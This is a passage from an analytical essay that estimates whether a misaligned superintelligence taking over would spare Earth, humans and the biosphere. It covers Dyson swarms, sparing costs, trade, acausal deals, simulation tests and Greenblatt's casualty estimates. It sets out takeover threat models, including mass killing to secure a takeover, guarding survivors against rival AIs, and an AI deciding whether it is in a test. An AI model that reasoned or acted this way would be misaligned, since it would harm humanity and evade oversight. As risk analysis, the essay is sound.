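Armstrong and Sandberg describe what known physics allows, and don't claim that anyone will do it. They admit that it isn't clear how to cool Mercury's core while taking the planet apart. They also assume complete automation, with machines building more machines and nobody sending spare parts. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* estimates much slower progress, with a swarm based around Mars taking up to fifty years to match the world's power consumption in 2019. Armstrong and Sandberg's finished Mercury swarm would produce about seven trillion times that much power.

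The timetable depends less on the details than this gap suggests, as long as the feedback works. If each five-year round multiplied the collectors by ten instead of several hundred, the job would still take only about 83 years.

The Earth would be a harder target. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, lists the energy it takes to lift a kilogram of material away from various bodies. For the Earth it is 63 million joules, compared with 9 million for Mercury, 3 million for the Moon and almost nothing for an asteroid. The cost falls as a planet shrinks, and for one of uniform density the average is three-fifths of the starting value. For the Earth's 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, this gives:

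0.6 × (6.3 × 10⁷) × (6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 2.3 × 10³² joules

This is the Earth's gravitational binding energy, the least energy needed to pull it apart completely. The real value is slightly higher because the core is denser than the rest. The Sun gives out this much energy in about a week, and enough to pull Mercury apart in about 80 minutes. If a finished swarm used a thirtieth of the sunlight it caught to lift material, as in the Mercury plan, it could supply the energy to dismantle the Earth in about seven months.

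Heat would kill everything on the surface long before the machine finished dismantling the planet. Even spread over a thousand years, dismantling the Earth would take about 40,000 times as much power as the sunlight that falls on it. If only a thousandth of that power turned into heat at the surface, the temperature there would pass 500 °C. If a tenth of the energy were lost as heat, the machine would have to spread the work over about twelve million years to keep the warming below 30 degrees.

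Most life on land would die even sooner, because it lives on the surface, which the machine would dig up first. The planet's top kilometre contains only about 0.02% of its mass.

A superintelligence building only solar collectors would not need to dismantle Earth, since Mercury would provide enough material. But one building as much computing hardware as possible would have a reason to, because Earth holds about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system. Unlike heating or shading the planet, taking it apart would leave nowhere for life to recover.

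### Removing mass from the Sun

Nearly all of the solar system's mass is in the Sun. The essay *On Eating the Sun* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would want that mass for building computers. The theoretical limit on a computer's speed depends on its total energy, and most of any object's energy is in its mass. The essay predicts that AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel within 10,000 years, and calls this a conservative estimate.

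Star lifting is the removal of gas from a star. A swarm could focus sunlight onto a small patch of the Sun's surface until the gas there got hot enough to escape. On a small scale, this would be good for life on Earth, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and a lighter star burns its fuel more slowly. Harry simulated the removal of 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, which would take about 1% of the Sun's output. In the simulation, the Earth stayed in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years, compared with 1.7 billion without star lifting.

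Star lifting on the scale that *On Eating the Sun* predicts would be much harder. At a hundred times Harry's rate, which would use all of the Sun's output, removing half of the Sun would take about 200 million years, or about 16 million with perfect efficiency. To finish in 10,000 years, even a perfectly efficient machine would need about 1,600 times the Sun's present output.

Lifting gas out of the Sun isn't impossible, because the gas is also fuel. Fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 more. But handling so much power without losing some of it would be difficult. If 1% escaped as heat, the Earth would be at about 300 °C.

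A slower machine would freeze the Earth instead. As the Sun lost mass, its pull would weaken, and by the time half its mass was gone, the Earth's orbit would be twice as wide. A star half as heavy as the Sun gives out only a few percent as much light, so at that distance the Earth would receive about a hundredth of the sunlight it gets now.

A patient superintelligence might have good reason to remove gas from the Sun, which is burning fuel that could be useful later. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) proposes reducing stars to about a tenth of the Sun's mass so that they last for trillions of years. A civilisation that gradually fed the removed gas back in might extend a Sun-like star's habitable lifetime to about 50 trillion years. But a star that small gives off roughly a thousandth of the Sun's light, so the Earth would stay habitable only if somebody moved it much closer.

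### What would happen first

If the machine expanded mainly on Earth, the first damage would come from waste heat or solar panels. If its energy use doubled every year, the planet would be 6 degrees warmer nine years after that use matched humanity's today. Yearly doubling isn't an extreme assumption in this literature, since Harry uses it for self-replicating construction drones and the Mercury plan implies a doubling every six or seven months.

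The nine-year figure assumes that the machine already uses as much energy as the whole human economy, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg start with at most a few square kilometres of equipment. A machine that began on Earth with one billion watts, about the output of a large power station, would need another fourteen doublings to match humanity's energy use. With yearly doubling, the 6 degrees of warming would come after about 23 years. In the Mercury plan, the Sun would disappear between about year 27 and year 31.

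These times are too close together, and the assumptions too rough, to give a reliable order. But if industry grew equally fast in both places, the heat would clearly come first. It would take less than one six-billionth of the Sun's output to make the Earth 30 degrees hotter, and more than 32 further doublings of energy use to reach a complete swarm.

Loss of sunlight would be the first threat to life on Earth if the machine moved into space early or grew slowly on the ground. At 1% annual growth in energy use, waste heat would take more than 600 years to warm the Earth by 6 degrees, while Mercury could be dismantled in 31 years. The machine would probably dismantle the Earth later, since the Moon, the asteroids and Mercury are all easier to mine. The Earth could have become uninhabitable in any of these ways before a machine removed a large part of the Sun.

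## What it would cost to keep humans and the biosphere alive

A machine that could do all this damage could also avoid it, for example by leaving a gap in its swarm or moving its factories off the Earth. Each precaution would use up something that it could otherwise have put towards its goal. The sparing cost is the share of its final resources that an agent gives up by keeping some living things or minds in existence:

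Sparing cost = 1 − (final resources if it spares them / final resources if it doesn't)

An agent that could have had a billion stars and ends up with one fewer has lost one billionth of what it could have had. The loss has to be measured as a share of the agent's final resources because a precaution that takes much of its energy early on may take only a tiny share of the energy it has later.

### A gap for the sunlight

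Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a small disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius of about 6,400 kilometres. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². So the Earth intercepts this share of it:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is 4.5 parts in ten billion. But the Earth moves, so a small gap fixed in one place would line up with it only briefly each year. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay about the suffering of animals and digital minds, considers two solutions. One is to keep a band empty all the way round the Earth's orbit. The band would be 2R wide and 2πd long, so its share of the sphere would be:

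(2R × 2πd) / 4πd² = R / d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

That is 4 parts in 100,000, or about 94,000 times as much as the small gap. The other solution is to give the collectors sensors and thrusters, so each can move aside before it blocks the Earth's light. Steerable collectors would lose only the 4.5 parts in ten billion, but they would be heavier and take longer to build. They would also need maintenance, because broken ones would drift into the gap.

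The empty band, which the essay presents as the option for simple mirrors that can't steer, wouldn't work for mirrors in ordinary orbits. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice, so these mirrors would keep passing through the band. Only a mirror light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold it in place could stay outside it.

Both calculations also treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. A gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, or 14 parts in a million of the swarm, for people on Earth to see the whole Sun. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, and a second layer of collectors near the Earth's orbit could catch that light, bringing the loss back towards 4.5 parts in ten billion.

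To keep the Earth habitable, the machine would have to leave a gap in the swarm for sunlight and point the swarm's radiators away from us. If it left only the gap, the radiators' infrared would add to the normal sunlight and warm the Earth by tens of degrees.

### Why a delay would cost more

The shares given so far are of the Sun's output alone. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If a machine eventually used them all, the sunlight reaching Earth would be less than one part in 10³⁰ of the machine's resources.

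A delay in setting out would affect far more than one star. The reachable universe's radius, 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year. A month's delay would lose about one part in 66 billion (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹). These proportions are nearly the same for any probe faster than 2% of the speed of light.

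One part in 66 billion is still about a quarter of a galaxy. By Ord's figures, thousands of stars move out of reach every second, so a machine that could start somewhere else would lose as much by leaving the Sun alone forever as it would from a delay of less than a thousandth of a second. Stars also burn fuel while the machine waits. The Sun has about five billion years left, so each year uses up about one part in five billion of its remaining light. If other stars lose a similar share, counting the burned fuel roughly doubles the loss from a delay.

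A machine that never leaves the solar system would instead lose much more sunlight by keeping the small gap open for Earth than by delaying a month. Over five billion years, the gap would let through as much sunlight as the whole Sun gives out in about 2.3 years.

Protecting the Earth could delay the machine because it would start with factories and power stations on the ground, and the fastest way to grow might be to keep adding to them. The heat from this would ruin the climate, so a careful machine would have to limit its growth until it had moved into space. It would still have some room to grow before then, since in Balbi and Lingam's model of waste heat, using 25 times as much energy as humanity does now would warm the Earth by only about 0.3 °C.

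The delay from protecting the Earth depends on how fast the machine's industry grows. If protection sets the machine back two doublings, the delay is two years when its industry doubles every year, but only two weeks when it doubles every week.

Some of this delay might not reduce how much of the universe the machine could reach. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. A machine could move its factories off the Earth while it was still improving its probes. And if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, a delay might not put any galaxies permanently out of reach.

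Living things are also a source of energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an indifferent machine could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if this were true of the whole planet, a finished Dyson swarm would need less than a thousandth of a second to collect as much energy as burning the entire biosphere would release.

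The fuel would be more useful early on, when it might help the machine launch its probes slightly sooner and reach a few more galaxies. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that this gain would be negligible compared with the time lost by keeping the Earth livable.

### What the published estimates include

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100. Christiano thinks that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year", and that people who expect extremely fast progress should expect a delay of only hours or days. At Ord's rate, a delay of two days loses one part in a trillion and a delay of five and a half years loses one part in a billion, so the loss from a month's delay is well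 within Christiano's range.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. It also distinguishes between three things that a machine might keep.

| What the machine keeps | What could still happen | Redwood's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic environmental damage | People lose control of their future | Probably less than one billionth |
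| People with living bodies | The oceans boil and the biosphere dies while people live in shelters | Less than preserving the Earth |
| People as uploads only | All biological life ends | About one trillionth, possibly less |

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. That is less than five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing food and running shelters would take much more, but even a thousand times those 800 billion watts would be less than a hundredth of the Earth's sunlight.

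Redwood doesn't count uploading as death if the person consents to it or would be happy with it on reflection. By that standard, everybody could survive in a solar system with no living cells, so a machine that cared only about people would have no reason to preserve the oceans and forests as well. Estimates of the resources needed to save humanity can therefore be much lower than estimates for saving the biosphere.

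Neither estimate of the delay comes from a detailed model of how a machine would build its industry. Redwood describes its notes as "pretty low-effort", and Christiano says the answer depends on how quickly AI develops. But the estimates could be wrong by a large factor without changing the result much. If protecting the Earth delayed the machine by ten months instead of one, it would still lose less than a billionth of the reachable universe.

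A delay would matter more to an impatient AI. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value it expected by about 0.4%, nearly 300 million times the share of galaxies lost. Even with a discount of about 0.001% a year, a month's delay would reduce that value by one part in a million. Redwood lists impatience as one reason an AI's slight concern for people might not save them, but adds that most impatient AIs would also have less to gain from taking over.

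### A small price still needs a reason

Some people who want faster AI development argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion. That $77 is the same share of his fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 items, he could buy only about two billion of them, so he probably still wouldn't buy the one you wanted.

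If a machine doesn't care whether the Earth survives and gets nothing in return for preserving it, then even the smallest use of resources is a reason not to preserve it. This is a good answer to the argument from size.

Readers objected that Arnault has given millions to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. One also thought it misleading to compare the Earth's sunlight to a gift, since people would only be asking to keep something they already have. Those objections may make Arnault a poor example, but Yudkowsky meant the comparison narrowly. He accepts that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", but says that the argument depends almost entirely on that condition.

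The analogy therefore doesn't apply to a machine that cares slightly about keeping the Earth alive. Suppose it would give up one part in a million of its resources to do so. If only one part in a billion is needed, the machine would be willing to give up a thousand times that amount. This is why Christiano thinks that even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than the resources a machine would gain by killing them. Soares doubts that a misaligned machine would have such a preference, and thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

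An AI might also care slightly about keeping humans alive and still do nothing. Redwood points out that people and organisations often fail to do cheap, very low-priority things unrelated to their other work, because somebody has to spend time arranging them. Arnault might be willing to give you $77 and never get round to it. Redwood thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion would probably do better, but considers such neglect plausible.

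### Guarding the survivors

If people survived, they might try to take back control. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might seriously rival the first. To prevent this, the first superintelligence would need to catch every attempt while people tried to evade its monitoring. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them.

Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, disagreed in a reply to Soares. He argued that giving each person several superintelligent guards would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use, and would take far less than a trillionth of the machine's resources. The guards could be copies of systems that the machine was already using everywhere else.

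Ten guards for each of eight billion people, at 1,000 watts per guard, would need 80 trillion watts, about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Shulman is therefore right that guards would take very little of the power available to a machine with a finished swarm. But 80 trillion watts is also more than four times as much power as humanity uses today, so a machine that was still building its first factories might have trouble supplying it.

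Guards might also fail. If the survivors had a one-in-a-billion chance of building a rival that took everything, the machine's expected loss would be one part in a billion, the same as from a delay of five and a half years. For the expected loss to be smaller than that from a month's delay, the chance would have to be below one in 66 billion. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems plausible for a machine with secure control of the solar system, but nobody can measure such small risks.

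The danger would be much greater while the machine was still taking over. If avoiding mass killing made its takeover 0.1 percentage points less likely to succeed, its expected loss would be a thousandth of everything it hoped to gain, more than 60 million times the loss from a month's delay. A machine willing to give up only a millionth of its gains for human survival would then choose mass killing. Redwood also thinks that very slight concern for humans would do little to prevent deaths at this stage, and that weaker AIs would be more likely to kill people because it would be harder for them to win otherwise.

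Accounting for guarding changes which kinds of life would take the fewest resources to keep. Uploads would be the easiest people to guard, because the machine would control the computers they ran on. People living freely on a preserved Earth would probably be the hardest. A biosphere without people would hardly need guarding, but the machine would still have to forgo the sunlight the biosphere needs and accept any delay in moving industry off the planet.

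## Reasons a dominant agent might preserve other minds, or not

If keeping the Earth habitable would take less than a billionth of a machine's resources, as Redwood Research estimates, even a very weak reason to do it could be enough. The machine might care about people a little, find them useful, or expect somebody else to reward it for sparing them. For most of these reasons, it would preserve much less than a living planet, and for some it would keep only stored brain scans.

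### Concern left over from training

AI companies train their systems on human writing and then reward them for being helpful. A system whose goals turned out badly wrong might still pick up some concern for people. Christiano knows of no plausible account of an AI's mind that would let us be confident it wouldn't care about people at all. He points out that humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its resources on many minor causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

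Whether an AI's slight concern for people would save them depends on how that concern grows with its wealth. A reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that counts killing a person as −1 and using a star as +1,000, so that killing all eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to spare people. But on Ord's figures, thousands of stars move out of reach every second, so it would kill everyone rather than accept a delay of more than about 20 minutes. An AI willing to give up a millionth of whatever it could have would wait for thousands of years.

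Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's notes, means this proportional kind of concern. He accepts that a fixed preference for human survival could be too small to matter beside the resources of galaxies. But he thinks even people who care mainly about consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. One critic replied that proportional concern makes sense for humans and parliaments but not for agents produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Neither had evidence about which kind of concern a superintelligence would have.

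Yudkowsky and Soares give a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI's many preferences would affect one another. People who want to conserve nature might still eradicate mosquitoes that kill children, or anaesthetise animals that larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to alter them too, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the result would be pleasant.

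Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. The two writers don't predict any of these outcomes, but use them to show that slight concern can take many forms, very few of them good for us. Soares thinks an AI might well care about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival.

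An AI that wants the universe to contain a certain kind of thing may replace the ones that already exist, since a better version is nearly always possible. This is less of a concern with an AI that is merely unwilling to harm those who are already here. A reader of Soares's essay suggested that training on human culture might produce respect for the boundaries of other beings, possibly including animals. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, and it wouldn't have to improve existing ones. It would only have to avoid interfering with them. That could protect whales and forests as well as people, whereas an AI concerned only with humans could keep them alive in a shelter without preserving other life.

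Greenblatt considers this kind of respect fairly natural, though not guaranteed. Another critic thought that if an AI had a decent chance of respecting what existing beings want, the alignment problem would be mostly solved. I don't think that follows if the respect is weak, because an AI could respect people enough to give up a billionth of its resources and still take control of the rest.

Language models already write as if they care about people. When a reader raised this with Soares, he answered that being able to predict how a caring person sounds is little evidence of caring. On the same page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, because many reasons to behave well in training wouldn't apply to an AI able to reshape the world.

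### Trade with people

People might also survive by being useful. Under the law of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 chips or 50 songs, while a person can make one chip or two songs. The machine gives up two chips for each song it makes, but the person gives up only half a chip. If the machine buys two songs from the person for two chips, it ends the hour with 98 chips and two songs. If it had made the songs itself, it would have had only 96 chips. The person ends up with two chips instead of the one they could have made in that hour.

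The example assumes that the person already has food, land and somewhere to live. If the same sunlight and space could run a second machine, the first machine could gain up to 100 chips an hour by replacing the person, compared with two by trading with them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky making this point with his figure of $77 for the Earth's sunlight. The law of comparative advantage doesn't imply that people could use that sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than it could produce itself.

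The usual comparison is to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after people invented the car. Soares notes that the remaining horses are there because some people like them. According to Dineen, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, Yudkowsky and Soares also recall in their book how well people once fed and looked after horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* answers that humans own the AIs and will spend some of the gains on things that other humans make, but admits that this is "not a mathematical deduction". The argument also depends on people keeping what they own, which they wouldn't if an AI took over. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that even in an orderly market, wages may not be enough to live on.

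An AI that can simply take what it wants has little reason to pay for it. In the example of the chips and songs, seizing the person's land would be worth trying if the chance of success were above 2%, assuming that the machine would lose only the trade if it failed. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a case in which an AI would try it with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. It concludes that comparative advantage leads to trade if people already have guarantees that protect them, but doesn't make them any safer if they don't. Nobody could enforce such guarantees against a singleton.

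Bargaining with AIs would be more useful before any of them became dominant. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI might prefer a guaranteed wage to a small chance of controlling everything. This could make a takeover less likely, but an AI that had already taken over would keep its side of a bargain only if it cared about doing so.

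Trade would also preserve only people whose work was worth more than the resources needed to keep them alive, along with whatever they needed to do that work, so it wouldn't give the agent a reason to preserve the oceans.

### Humans as specimens

In a letter addressed to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) argues that humans could be a useful source of data. We are an advanced species that evolved, so studying us might help an AI deal with others it meets. Chakrabarti adds that the AI will know much more later and might then discover a reason to want a biosphere. Rebuilding one at that point might take more resources than keeping the original.

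These arguments support keeping information about living things. Once a machine had recorded the genomes, brains and behaviour of enough of them, it would learn very little from another million animals. It might keep a few people in something like a zoo, or run simulations and keep nobody. The argument for keeping living specimens is stronger while the machine still has a lot to learn about them, but that is also when it would gain the most from using the Earth's materials. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues more broadly that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

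Chakrabarti also suggests that an AI might spare its makers to set an example. An AI spread across many stars couldn't closely supervise the agents it created, because no signal can travel faster than light. If it established a norm that creations don't destroy their creators, it might have less to fear from those agents. But if it could build agents that reliably followed such a norm, it could build them to be loyal directly. If it couldn't, there is little reason to think they would copy its example.

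### Selling stored minds to aliens

Soares finds it plausible that a machine would scan people's brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the scans. In his scenario, friendly aliens pay with resources that the machine can turn into paperclips, then give the humans a small place to live. He doesn't think this would show any goodwill on the machine's part, since the humans would owe their survival entirely to the aliens' compassion.

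The machine would have to expect enough in return for preserving people. Redwood estimates that keeping people only as uploads would take about a trillionth of the machine's resources. If the chance of ever meeting a buyer were 1%, the buyer would have to offer more than one ten-billionth of the machine's resources, which is at least 100 billion stars on Ord's figures. The machine could use fewer resources by scanning a few thousand people instead of all eight billion.

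The aliens would also have to want humans in particular. The reader who invented the AI with a price for each killing thinks the aliens would have to be sad that humans didn't exist, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else. That reader gives all the reasons involving aliens a combined probability of 5–10%. Soares agrees that a sale is a specific and narrow outcome, and doubts that it is more likely than not. But he expects evolved minds to have more in common with one another than with a misaligned AI, so he thinks some aliens might care about things we would recognise.

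If aliens bought stored human minds, it isn't obvious that anyone would have survived. Soares asks what we should say if the aliens bought several copies of a person, altered them, or started running them billions of years later. Greenblatt agrees that a stored mind that never runs again is dead, but he thinks running some uploads takes so few resources that a machine would do it if it had any motive at all.

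The possibility of aliens could also give an AI a reason to keep people alive on Earth. Chakrabarti points out that aliens might judge an AI by how it treated its makers, and might even be watching already. Keeping only scans of human brains wouldn't reassure them. This argument works only if the aliens would find out what happened and care about it, and if the AI needed something from them badly enough to worry.

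### Deals between agents that never meet

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other does. The usual example relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, which implies that history has many branches. In some of them, people may have built a superintelligence that does what they want.

1. The winners in those branches would like humans elsewhere to survive.
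2. They work out which misaligned AIs are likely to exist in other branches, and what those AIs value.
3. They make some paperclips, for example, but only if they predict that an AI that wants paperclips would spare its humans in return.
4. The paperclip AI works out that such people probably exist and what they are likely to do. It spares its humans so that there will be more paperclips overall.

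This trade works only if each side can predict the other accurately and the AI cares about paperclips in places it can never reach or observe. The AI must also accept that its own choice is a reason to expect something in return, even though nothing it does can affect the people who would provide it. Redwood Research acknowledges that an AI might not care about any of this.

The winners would probably have enough resources to compensate misaligned AIs for sparing the Earth. Suppose the winners hold 1% of the branches, misaligned AIs hold the rest, and sparing the Earth takes a billionth of each AI's resources. Compensating all of those AIs would take about one ten-millionth of the winners' resources. If the winners held only one branch in a million, it would take about a thousandth. One commenter gives this route about a 1% chance because surviving branches would be too rare to have much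 to bargain with. They would have to be extremely rare, though, before the winners couldn't make the trade at all.

The winners might not want to rescue us. A billionth of the reachable universe is at least a trillion stars, so they would be giving up more than 100 stars for each person they rescued. If they just wanted there to be more happy people, they could do far better by using those stars themselves. Soares makes this objection to acausal rescue in general. The rescuers would have to value the rescue more than anything else they could do with the same resources, and he asks why anyone would choose us over giant gold obelisks. They would have to care much more about people who already exist elsewhere than about people they could create at home. Some might, and Greenblatt points out that even if nearly all of them had better uses for their resources, a tiny fraction of them spending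 generously could be enough.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes this kind of trade from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which nobody makes a deal. An agent reasons that if the universe is large enough, others somewhere make decisions in much the same way, so its own choice is evidence of theirs. If it cooperates, they probably do too. The more similar the agents are, the more reason each has to cooperate. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny amount about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares says ECL has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has tried to look at it closely.

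### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running our world if it is a simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could.

The host might care about places it doesn't control. It could influence them by doing things that agents there care about if it predicts that those agents will behave in a certain way. If enough of the host's members supported the same rules, those rules would be cosmic norms. A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out these norms, and might follow them out of self-interest. If the only reasons to follow them were moral, an AI without moral motives would ignore them.

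*What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out five assumptions behind this. Advanced civilisations would have to be rational, able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Some of those preferences would have to give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%.

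Following the cosmic host's norms would lead an AI to preserve life on Earth only if those norms protected it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that they might forbid us to colonise moons where we found simple life, and an AI following a rule like that would presumably leave the Earth alone too. But Bostrom doesn't claim to know what the norms are, and he describes circumstances in which the host would have no interest in protecting us. If most of its members were AIs that had escaped their makers' control, and such AIs nearly always ended up with the same goal, they might prefer us to fail at alignment as well, because our AI would then become their ally.

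Bostrom thinks the host would probably care more about how cooperative a new AI was than about its exact goals, so it might prefer AIs whose goals can mostly be satisfied with limited resources. Human goals are fairly easy to satisfy this way, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. If failed alignment tended to produce AIs with competing and insatiable goals, the host would have a reason to want us to succeed. That would be encouraging for people trying to solve alignment, but it wouldn't necessarily help them if they failed.

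### Suspecting a test

An AI that rejects acausal trade might still worry that its world isn't real. Christiano suggests that people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and then give resources to the ones that behave kindly. A real AI that had just won couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones. Chakrabarti writes in a letter that an AI that destroyed humans or their ecosystem in such a test would show that it was untrustworthy. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes persuading an AI that it may be inside many levels of simulation, so that it can never be certain that nobody is watching.

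Let q be the probability that the AI gives to being in a test, c the share of its resources it loses by sparing life if the world is real, and r the reward for passing, as a share of the same total. Sparing life is worthwhile if:

q × r > (1 − q) × c

If q is 1% and c is one billionth, r has to be more than about one part in ten million, which is at least 100 trillion stars. A reward of a single star wouldn't persuade an AI that valued every star equally unless it was almost certain that it was in a simulation, but it might persuade an AI that could do nearly everything it wanted with one star.

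Testing an AI in simulations might work even if it refuses to trade acausally, but someone would still have to reward it for passing. Soares doubts that there are enough simulators who care about humans in particular and would reward the AI with paperclips. The AI also has to guess what its testers want. If it thinks they are checking how it treats people, it might keep people in shelters but still clear the forests. If it thinks they are just as likely to reward fast growth, the tests give it no reason to hold back.

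### Reasons to do harm

If sparing people takes so little that slight concern could save them, slight dislike could also kill them. Redwood Research considers this unlikely but possible. People feature heavily in training, so an AI might end up with strange preferences about them, such as wanting to change them so much that they would regard it as being killed. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on such a preference would probably replace it with one less specific to the people now alive. Someone might also threaten to make humans suffer, which could produce outcomes worse than death.

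The AI might instead have plans for the Earth itself. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre. The Earth would be nearly everything such an AI cared about, so leaving half of it to wildlife would mean giving up half of what it wanted. Sparing the Earth is a small sacrifice for an AI that values the resources of billions of galaxies, but those galaxies would be irrelevant to this one. One of Greenblatt's critics listed other goals that could do the same damage, such as growing the economy, making the planet beautiful, or creating lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that an AI could ruin the Earth and still easily keep humans alive somewhere else. Even if that is true, it wouldn't help sea life.

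An impatient AI would have less reason to wait while people reached safety, and one at war with other AIs might be unable to wait. An AI might also behave irrationally. Levin, who wrote a reply to Greenblatt's notes, points out that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI like that might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself, so we can't predict much about what it would do by calculating the share of galaxies it would lose.

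### Putting numbers on survival

There are no data on what superintelligences do after taking over, so every probability here is somebody's judgement. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken effectively all power and would kill everyone if they had no motive to keep people alive. He counts the outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

His estimate for deaths from industrial expansion has several steps. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive isn't enough at 20%. This gives:

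0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. He also sees a 30% chance that the motive is strong enough for the AIs to give up more than a thousandth of their resources. That lowers the chance of the motive being too weak from 20% to about 15%, and raises the result to about 72%. He then raises it slightly more because some AIs might not want rapid expansion. This leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. He doesn't derive the extinction figure from anything else.

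| Cause | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 22% if the causes are independent, and Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore:

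0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt puts this at around 50%. He bases his figure for the takeover partly on an analogy with human coups, which often kill few people. A reader objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that governments living off mineral wealth also need very few of their citizens. Another reader worried that an AI might start a nuclear war to get people out of the way. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

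The 85% chance that a small motive exists matters most. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at roughly 50% and said that trade, including acausal trade, mattered more. If kindness and trade are independent, trade has to provide a motive about 70% of the time for the total to reach 85%. Without trade, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 40%. So much of the optimism in his estimate comes from motives involving aliens, other branches and simulations, which are the hardest to assess reliably.

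The commenter who gave 5–10% to reasons involving aliens put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Training contributed only about 1%, because the commenter thinks developers who got an AI to care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 10–15%, and leaving his other steps unchanged, gives only an 8–12% chance of a small but sufficient motive.

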